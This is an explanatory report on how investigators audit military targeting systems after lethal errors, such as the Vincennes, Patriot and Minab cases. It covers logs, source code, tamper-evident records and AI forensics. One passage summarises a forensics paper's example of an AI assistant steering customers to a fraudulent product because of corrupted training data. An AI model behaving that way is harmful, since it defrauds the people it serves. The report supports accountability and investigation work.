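# Auditing the decisions of military autonomous systems after a lethal error, and the limits of after-the-fact explanation

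## How a machine-assisted decision to fire is made, and who investigates it

Armed forces use software at almost every stage of an attack. Radar computers find and follow aircraft, databases hold the coordinates of buildings, and some programs rank targets or fire without waiting for a person. When such an attack kills the wrong people, investigators have to work out why the target looked valid. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. The Vincennes crew decided within minutes, while the intelligence on the Minab site went back years. In both kinds of case, investigators need to audit the decision logic, which is all the rules, thresholds, learned models, stored data and human approval steps that turn input into a choice of target.

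### A ship's air defence

A missile at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. In that time a ship's crew and computers must detect it, decide whether it is a threat, choose a weapon and fire, preferably with time left for a second shot. The US Navy calls this the detect-to-engage sequence. Its main system for this is Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, says Aegis compresses the sequence into seconds.

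The process begins with software, which discards radar echoes that look like waves or noise and joins the rest into tracks. A track is the system's running record of one detected object: its position, speed and assigned identity. Aegis merges data from several sensors into a single track file, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. On networked ships, some of the measurements may come from another vessel's radar. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the operator sees a symbol on a screen, not the echoes behind it. If the software attaches one aircraft's data to another aircraft's track, anyone who relies on that track is reasoning about an object that does not exist.

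Next, the software and the watch team classify the aircraft. The ship sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since it may be a civilian aircraft that cannot answer military codes or a friendly one with a broken transponder, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. The software and the team therefore also consider the aircraft's speed, height, and position relative to borders and civil airways. An operator who listens for radar emissions may report that the aircraft's radar has stopped sweeping and now holds on one object, which suggests an imminent launch. They use this evidence to assign a label such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile.

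Some of these steps run on rules that the crew enter, which navies call doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for combat-system manuals, describes a function for entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. The computer then ranks the threats and pairs each with a weapon. Normally the commanding officer, or an officer with delegated authority, checks the tactical picture against the rules of engagement and orders the launch. The computer then predicts where the missile and target will meet.

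According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, the Ship Self-Defense System on some vessels shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and releases decoys itself. Because the hardware is the same in either mode, an auditor needs to know which mode was on to determine whether a person chose the target.

### A planned strike on a building

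For a building, a satellite photograph, an intercepted message or an informant's report takes the place of the radar echo, and it may be years old. A database record with an identifying number and coordinates takes the place of the track. Analysts classify the building by recording what they think it is for. The database record, or the file built on it, contains the written target conclusion, which states that an object is a valid military target and why.

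The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes how American staffs developed targets at the time. Analysts prepared an electronic folder for each target, and a central store, the Modernized Integrated Database, held the facts about facilities. Only accounts with the code of a "responsible producer", an organisation with authority over that subject, could create, update or delete records in the database's controlled part. Other organisations with the right permissions could nominate a new record or file a data change request, which the responsible producer then reviewed. This arrangement keeps out careless edits, but an analyst who notices that a barracks has become something else may be unable to correct the record and has to rely on another office to act on the request.

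The target then moves from the folder to nomination. Intelligence staff vet it by checking that the supporting intelligence is accurate. The command's staff validate it by checking that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Planners choose aim points and use software to estimate the blast, lawyers advise, and a commander approves. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates plays no part in choosing the target, so it can hit a school without malfunctioning.

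Decision-support software is used mostly in the middle of this chain, where it gathers intelligence onto one screen and proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The decision still depends on the underlying record, as it did before such software. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the 2016 manual's bolded warning that "failure to exercise due diligence in target development" can, in extreme cases, have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

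### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system only proposes actions for a person to approve. In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) placed weapons along a spectrum of autonomy. A homing missile follows a target that a person picked before launch. A missile-defence system can pick its own targets while an operator supervises and can step in. A loitering munition circles an area, searches for targets, and attacks them without human involvement.

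Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The machine may still find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot. The classification does not depend on how long the operator looked or whether the screen showed anything other than the machine's suggestion.

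The directive requires designers to build weapon systems on technology and data that the staff concerned can inspect, audit and explain. It does not apply to other systems, so it arguably does not cover a headquarters program that ranks buildings for another unit's missiles. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, call for auditable methods in all of the department's AI capabilities, but only as a general principle, without the approval process that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons.

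These definitions may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update amid wide disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June to issue a new version of the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear from public sources whether the new version has been issued, so anyone auditing an incident from late 2026 would first have to establish which version was in force.

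### Hand-written rules and learned models

How a machine reaches its result affects the auditor more than whether it proposes or fires. Suppose a ship's doctrine has a rule that marks a track as suspect if it is closing at more than 500 knots, lies outside every civil airway and has not answered IFF for 20 seconds (the numbers are invented). An auditor with the rule and the recorded track can check by hand whether the rule applied. If the result was wrong, the auditor can identify the clause that produced it, and can ask the person who chose 20 seconds why it was not 60.

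Engineers train a model by giving a program many labelled examples, such as photographs of trucks and missile launchers. The program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting model consists of those numbers rather than written rules, so an auditor could read every one of them and still not know why a certain roof scored 0.83 for "military". An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, describes the difficulty as seeing what goes in and what comes out but not necessarily the process between.

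An auditor can examine the training images and their labels, the test results, the version number, and the threshold. If the software flags everything above 0.80, a person chose that threshold and may have recorded why. To investigate the model itself, the auditor has to experiment by running it on the same input and on altered versions of that input.

Hand-written rules can be harder to audit than the example suggests. A large combat system has many of them, and individually sensible rules can combine badly. Crews can also change doctrine at sea, so the manual shows which settings were possible but not which were active on the night. Real systems often feed the output of a learned classifier into a written rule, in which case the auditor can read the rule but must test the classifier.

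### What may have gone wrong

Four possible causes recur in these inquiries. In a design fault, the system worked as built, but its design gives wrong results in conditions it was meant to handle. In a data fault, the system's logic worked as intended on information that was wrong or out of date. In a maintenance or configuration fault, the equipment differed from what engineers had tested because a part had failed, a setting was wrong or somebody had missed an update. Misapplied judgement means a person had the information and authority to decide correctly but did not, or used the system outside the conditions for which it had been tested. Enemy jamming or deception can contribute to any of the four.

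The Department of Defense's directive defines failure more loosely, as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A planned strike on a misidentified building fits this definition awkwardly, because the planners intended to hit the building but were wrong about its use. The definition also covers unacceptable collateral damage, which may include such a strike, but its core better fits a weapon that strays from its target than a strike based on an incorrect file.

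The causes can occur together, and one can hide another. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier; both crew members ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had come on duty unaware that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the returning jets appeared on its screens as unknown. The malfunction was a maintenance fault, but the decision to fire was also a case of misapplied judgement. Investigators found it neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. If nothing on the consoles warned the new watch that IFF was down, their design may also have been at fault.

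The Minab strike also appears to have had a mixture of causes. According to press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), American officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. The first two are data faults. The third is harder to classify, because it could mean that users were careless, that the product led them to trust it too much, or both. To find out which, investigators need to test the system as well as conduct interviews.

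### Who investigates

International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes but, as Just Security points out, largely leaves the method to them. One incident may lead to several kinds of inquiry, with considerably different access to evidence.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it can usually see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Intelligence and operations staff of the attacking force | Images from after the strike, weapon video, intercepted signals | To judge whether the attack worked |
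| Command investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints | Logs, classified files, interviews with the crew or staff | To establish facts and fix problems; may recommend discipline |
| Safety board | Safety specialists within the armed forces | Much the same, plus statements that witnesses give in confidence | To prevent a repeat, not to punish |
| Outside fact-finding mission | A UN body or another independent organisation | Survivors, weapon fragments, satellite and phone images; military records only if the state shares them | To give a public account and name those responsible where it can |
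| Criminal case | Prosecutors, before a military, civilian or international court | Whatever the court can compel or a state will release, with limits on secret material | To decide the guilt of particular people |

The first inquiry after a strike, battle damage assessment, is often the least suited to finding an error. The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* places it within "combat assessment", next to the study of how well the munitions worked. Staff doing it want to know whether the building came down. They can confirm this from photographs of a collapsed roof, which don't show who was underneath.

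Most of what the public learns from inside the system comes from command investigations. In the US Navy, the investigating officer writes findings of fact, opinions and recommendations, which senior commanders then approve or change. In the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Command Investigation into the Combining Gear Casualty on Board USS Fort Worth* (2016), about a wrecked gearbox, a captain's original report is dated 11 February. Two higher commands then reviewed it, one of which added a supplementary investigation, and the fleet commander signed the final endorsement on 14 September, approving the contents "except as further modified". Readers therefore need to check whose opinion they are reading. The commander who orders the inquiry may also belong to the organisation that set the training schedule or accepted the faulty equipment, which is a conflict of interest.

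Safety boards deal with part of that problem by promising witnesses confidentiality. A technician who skipped a check is more likely to admit it if the statement cannot be used to support a charge. As a result, in American practice, the most candid material generally stays inside the armed forces. These boards also developed to investigate accidents, so a missile fired at a friendly jet fits their role much better than one that landed exactly where a planner aimed it.

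An outside mission can establish who died, and often which weapon killed them, without the attacker's help, but it usually cannot get the target file or the software. Prosecutors may have the power to demand both, but they need them only to prove what a particular person did and knew. Just Security argues that incidents involving AI are more likely to come from collective failures, such as poor training, thin testing or over-reliance on certain kinds of data, and that states which look only for war crimes will miss these failures. But it also notes a long-standing complaint that states are too quick to call civilian deaths accidents.

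One event can also lead to separate inquiries that move at different speeds. An investigation of the Minab strike opened in March 2026, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part. Its results were unpublished when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the attack.

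## What machine logs record and what they leave out

A command investigation usually starts from the log, the system's time-stamped record of its inputs, internal states, outputs and operator actions. A log doesn't depend on anyone's memory, so it can overturn an account that a crew gave in good faith. But engineers decide in advance what a system will store, mostly for use in repairs. Investigators may therefore find an aircraft's height for every second of its flight but nothing about what the operator was looking at.

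### The layers of a log

| Layer | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as radar echoes or camera frames | What reached the sensors? | What the sensors missed |
| Tracks | Where did the system place each object, and how was it moving? | Whether the software joined the right echoes together |
| Classifications, with scores | What label did the object get, and by what margin? | Which features of the input produced the score |
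| Screen contents | What could the operator see? | Whether the operator read it |
| Operator inputs | Which controls did people use, and when? | What they said aloud, and what they meant to do |
| Weapon commands | What order went to which weapon, and when? | The grounds for the order |
| Software version and settings | Which rules, models and thresholds were active? | How they behave together on this input |

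Most systems keep only some of these layers. Raw data are bulky, so designers often store the tracks and discard the echoes, after which nobody can check the tracks. Classifications can also lose detail. If the log holds only the label "military", a building that barely passed a threshold of 0.80 looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

Investigators can easily overlook what was on the screen. A computer can store an aircraft's correct height without displaying it, or display it on a console that nobody is watching. To reconstruct what an operator saw, investigators need to know at least which object the operator had selected and which windows were open.

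### How records disappear or change

The data closest to the decision are usually lost first. A processor overwrites its working memory within a fraction of a second, so intermediate results survive only if the system copies them to storage. Many recorders also write over their oldest entries once they are full. If the crew leaves such a recorder running after an incident, it may erase the record of the incident before an investigator arrives.

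A loitering munition destroys its memory on impact, so its log survives only if it sent the data by radio first. The victim's records can also be lost. According to AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals*, an aviation website's account of the Iran Air disaster, searchers never found the airliner's voice or flight data recorder. Investigators therefore had no cockpit recording to show whether the pilots heard the American warnings.

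When several units take part in an incident, differences between their clocks can make the order of events uncertain. For example, a headquarters log may record an order to hold fire at 12:00:04, and a ship's log may record a launch at 12:00:05. If the clocks were two seconds apart, the launch may have come first. When both logs contain the same event, such as a radio call, investigators can use it to measure the offset between the clocks and correct for it. Time zones can cause similar confusion. The official investigation gives the Iran Air flight's departure time as 10:17 local time, while *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, gives it as 09:47. *The Fog of War* also lists a time-zone change among the reasons a sailor who checked the flight schedule that morning found no such flight.

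Someone may also alter a log. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) ask for three properties in a record used to assign responsibility: everything in it must have happened, everything that should be in it must be there, and neither accidents such as fire and water nor malicious acts should be able to change it later. No recorder fully meets the last requirement, so engineers often aim at least to make changes detectable.

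A hash chain is the usual way to detect changes to a log. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different string. Each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes "unknown" to "hostile" in entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A forger could recalculate every later hash, so the system must regularly send its latest hash to a place the forger doesn't control, or sign it with a secret key the forger doesn't have. Sending hashes elsewhere also reveals if someone has cut off the end of the log. The chain can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it, such as a reading from a faulty sensor.

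### The tapes from USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's radar detected it at 06:47 UTC, 47 nautical miles away, and the crew soon reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer. At about 06:54 the ship fired two missiles. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact.

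The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. A courier took magnetic tapes from three of the ship's computers, which handled radar, command decisions and weapons control, to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. Staff there signed for the tapes, copied everything except less than 1 per cent of one non-critical tape, and extracted the data.

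The recorded flight was very different from the one the crew described.

| Moment | On the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 06:50 | Transponder code 6760, in a mode that civil aircraft use | A military code, 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 25 miles away | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles away | 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
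| Shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| Impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The ship's own situation report to its commanders put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. The first public account contained the same error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described a plane diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's team established from the tapes, testimony from the nearby frigate USS Sides and separate intelligence that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its corridor and had sent only the civil code. On the tapes, the ship's independent radar measurements and the heights reported by the airliner's transponder both show the climb.

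The tapes also helped explain the military code. To query an aircraft, an operator had to place an electronic "gate" around its position, and the gate did not follow the aircraft as it moved. From the recorded console actions, analysts worked out that the identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while his gate stayed near the airfield. Weather data indicated that radio signals were travelling unusually far near the sea surface, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. The supervisor then attributed the reply to the airliner. This explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the report, called the explanation "plausible" and said the source of the signal could not be verified.

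The reports that the aircraft was diving were harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's range and altitude, reported falling altitude in the last half-minute before firing. Crist reasoned that the coordinator's console must have shown a steady climb, so the coordinator could not have been reading from it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man already sure he faced an F-14 had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or had mixed up the two figures on his display. One of the wrong altitudes, 7,800 feet, was apparently a genuine reading that at least one crew member placed at the wrong moment, since the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after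 the missile hit it.

Analysts had no way to extract the data from the part of Aegis that drove the displays, so those data could not settle any of this. They could reconstruct the actions of many console operators, but not those of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer. The timeline of conversations inside the ship depends on testimony, and investigators had to estimate some of the times. One officer remembered jumping up and calling out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raising his hand in reply. The tapes could not have recorded how much weight the captain gave to the warning.

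No tapes were available from other ships either. In Fogarty's timeline, an operator on the frigate Sides recalled judging the aircraft to be a civil flight about three minutes before the missiles hit, which would have left time for someone to speak up. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that the frigate's specialists identified the aircraft's commercial code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired.

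Some evidence came from outside the combat system. The British warship HMS Beaver supplied recordings of the radio warnings, and Cox writes that a camera team aboard the Vincennes filmed confusion and shouting among the crew. The equipment came under suspicion early, after the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* revealed that the ship's main radar had broken down and been repaired in June. A later check of the IFF antenna also found a dead component. Fogarty nevertheless concluded that no maintenance problem had contributed and that Aegis had worked as designed.

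He recommended no discipline, but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large shared screens, which lacked it, and to make the query gate follow the selected aircraft. Relatives of the dead later sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis.

### The reassigned track number

One explanation for the supposed dive involves the airliner's track number rather than distorted memory. Warships share their tracks over a radio link, and each number must identify the same object on every ship. Dotterway (1992) traced what happened to the airliner's number in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis based partly on interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers.

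The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The Sides detected it at almost the same time and, after briefly losing the link, reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. By coincidence, another American ship then gave 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and the link carried that track to the Vincennes. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. According to Rogers, the answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Aegis kept the same internal number for the airliner throughout, but operators could not see it.

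The tapes contain evidence for this. In the minute beginning at 06:52, someone at a fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. The object was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the recorded data before the missiles hit, yet two crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots. Dotterway also compared 18 recollections of altitude with the recorded values. Most of those from earlier in the flight were within 2,000 feet, while most of the later ones were much too low.

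The US Department of Defense's report denies that a track mix-up occurred, but it tested whether the number 4131 had ever referred to two aircraft. Dotterway's argument concerns 4474, so the denial doesn't address it. The report's timeline is a stronger objection. According to the timeline, the system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, before the coordinator made his final reports of falling altitude. The mix-up may have given the crew the idea of a dive, but on this timeline it cannot have supplied the later readings.

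Cox tells the story of the reassigned number as established fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats it as one possible explanation. That caution seems right, because the tapes show that somebody on the ship called up the wrong aircraft, but Rogers's question and the spoken reply come from his own recollection.

### An "ethical black box" for robots

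Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. They argued that deploying a robot without one would be irresponsible. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The standard was written for robots that interact with people, such as companions and guides, not for weapons, but anyone designing a recorder for a weapon would face the same choices.

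The recorder logs sensor readings, the commands sent to motors, the positions the motors actually reached and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft allows a robot to use its own recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but notes that this would break the one-way rule.

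Each recorder holds one record describing the robot and the person responsible for it, one describing the stored data, and a fixed number of operational records. Once the space for operational records is full, each new one replaces the oldest. Every operational record includes the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's own clock, so an investigator can see any difference between the two.

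The draft is much weaker on decisions. Its fields for a decision code and a reason are optional, as are those for camera images, sound and motor commands, so a manufacturer could comply by recording little more than a series of time stamps. Even a completed reason field holds only what the control software writes there. For a hand-written rule, that might be the rule's number, but a learned model has no rule number to record. Each record also ends with a checksum, a short value calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which will catch accidental corruption but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

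### Access to the evidence and how fast it fades

Investigators may not have access to a system's logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a process for investigating AI systems after an incident, organised by how much of the system the investigator can reach. With white-box access, the investigator can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned), its training data and the record of how developers built it. Grey-box access covers the deployed system, including logs, settings and instructions to the model, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to the inputs, the outputs and whatever else is visible from outside.

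The paper's running example is an imaginary AI assistant at a financial firm that steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator sees only the harmful outputs and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model, so its conclusion is weak. After a military strike, the contractor might be in the supplier's position, the armed force in the firm's and a UN mission in the regulator's, though real access is usually patchier than that.

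The process has four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting), and investigators should collect the evidence that fades fastest first. Digital investigators have long worked from such an "order of volatility" for ordinary computers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version for AI runs from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

1. the processor memory that holds a model's intermediate results;
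2. the complete input put together for one answer, including instructions and any documents the system looked up;
3. messages and commands on their way to other programs;
4. the working memory of the host computer;
5. logs of requests and responses;
6. the database of documents that the system searches;
7. saved records of an AI agent's actions, and its accumulated memory;
8. the model's weights;
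9. the training data and the history of the model's development.

The first three are usually lost unless someone arranged beforehand to capture them. Logs last longer, if they exist, and legal duties to keep records mostly apply to them. The weights and training data are the most stable and often the most informative about a model's faults, but the developer usually keeps them. As a result, the people who first notice the harm are often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it.

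Preserving a copy may not be enough either, because AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, and databases and models change between the incident and the inquiry. Investigators can hash and sign the files they hold, but an outsider also needs proof that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed action and the exact model, settings and stored data behind it. They describe their process as a starting point and have not yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

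### From events to causes

A log shows what happened inside a system, but it shows why only if the system also recorded the variables that decided the outcome. Kacianka and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase. An hour later the vase is broken, and the robot's log contains a series of collisions. Collisions with walls come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns. One collision comes 15 seconds after the previous one, so the robot probably hit the vase, but it may have hit a cat that then jumped into the vase. The answer might be clear if the robot had recorded its position every few seconds. A log contains only the kinds of event that its designers expected, and the robot's designers had not expected this question.

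Kacianka and colleagues trace causes from such a log by drawing a diagram with a point for each recorded fact. Solid arrows mark the causal links that appear in the log, and dashed arrows mark links that ought to exist given how the system and the physical world work. The explanation for the false F-14 code on the Vincennes depends heavily on dashed arrows, because analysts had a recorded console action and had to infer the rest from the design of the query gate and the state of the atmosphere.

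How much a log can explain depends on what made the decision. For a written rule, it is enough to log the rule and the few values it used. For a learned classifier, the log can include the image, the model version and the score, but no readable reason for the score. On the Vincennes, much depended on what the coordinator and the captain believed about the aircraft, which the ship had no means of recording.

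## What design documents and source code can show

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, an American Patriot air-defence unit at Dhahran, never fired at the missile and had no data recorder running. Investigators could still work out why the battery never fired, because the cause was in its software, which they could read. Unlike a log, which records what a system did on one occasion, source code shows what the system will do every time the same conditions come up. Design documents show what its builders wanted and what they knew.

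### What each document proves

Requirements are the buyer's written statements of what a system must do, such as how many objects it must track or how long it must run without a restart. They show what the buyer asked for and what it left out. An investigator who concludes that a system "worked as designed" has compared it with its requirements, which may be poor. Admiral Fogarty reached that conclusion about Aegis after the Vincennes disaster. Ding (2024) found in *Machine Failing* that in the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, had pressed for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA at only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. By Ding's count, the official report on the disaster mentions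 the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt the wrong people and gives a safeguard against each. It is good evidence of what the designers foresaw. If the safeguard is "the operator will notice", an auditor should look for a test in which operators did notice. A missing hazard is harder to interpret, because the designers may have overlooked it or decided to leave it out.

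Classification criteria and thresholds let an auditor calculate which objects the system would label hostile. They rarely include the reason for choosing a number, which may be recorded in a separate study or not at all. When the manual or the requirements differ from the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it, the code determines what the system does. The auditor also has to show that the system was running this version at the time of the error, and may need the contractor's permission to see the code. The change history gives the date and author of each alteration, usually with a reason. Together with fault reports, it can establish who knew about a problem and when.

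Test reports show the conditions that engineers tried and the failures they saw. They can also make a system look better than it is. Ding describes a 1988 government audit of Aegis testing, which found that the tested and fielded versions differed and that crews could guess roughly when and from where the test threats would come. Operator manuals show what the armed force told its crews about the system's limits. They can support a finding that nobody warned the crew, but a warning in a manual doesn't prove that anyone read it.

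### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the Dhahran failure and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and calculated a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it, and it ignored anything outside the gate.

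The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds before using it. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats for ever, as one third does in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut off the rest of the digits.

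GAO gives the accumulated error, but the error per tick is easy to work out. If one of the 24 bits holds the sign, the stored value is 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, which is slightly less than a tenth:

- Error per tick: 0.1 − (838,860 ÷ 8,388,608) ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 360,000 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: about 0.343 seconds

This agrees with GAO's figure of 0.3433 seconds. GAO also calculated how far the error moved the gate away from the target.

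| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its own width. The distances in the table imply a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere. At the slower speed the shift would be about 575 metres, still far more than enough for the system to lose the missile.

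This explanation leaves out a step. To predict where a missile will be, the software needs the time since the last detection. If both clock readings contain the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. The full error of a third of a second can matter only if the program handled the two readings differently somewhere. The published report doesn't say where, although GAO's staff did read the instructions that caused the inaccuracy.

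The investigators checked the Army's analysis against a description of the computer's architecture, the programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, and selected machine instructions. They also tested the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves. Explicit code run on the same computer gives the same wrong time whenever it gets the same count of ticks, so they needed only the code and the number of hours the battery had been on, not a recording of that Scud. This proof shows why the battery didn't engage the Scud, but not that an interceptor would have hit it.

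The documents also show how much the Army knew beforehand. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, to move often and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard bases and cities. American commanders refused to attach portable data recorders because they feared a recorder might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the office in Alabama that managed Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

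Officials there thought the Israeli case unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they did not extrapolate from the Israeli figures, a short calculation that would have given them the 20-hour limit. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

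GAO says the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents that put the tape carrying the software in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right if the tape spent two days travelling within the country. Its location on the 25th matters for judging the people involved, but doesn't change the cause of the failure.

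### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft, this time without a comparable arithmetic error. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the RAF Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

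The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. Patriot identified hostile missiles from their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the data Patriot analysed, and adds that the Tornado was flying as one of a pair.

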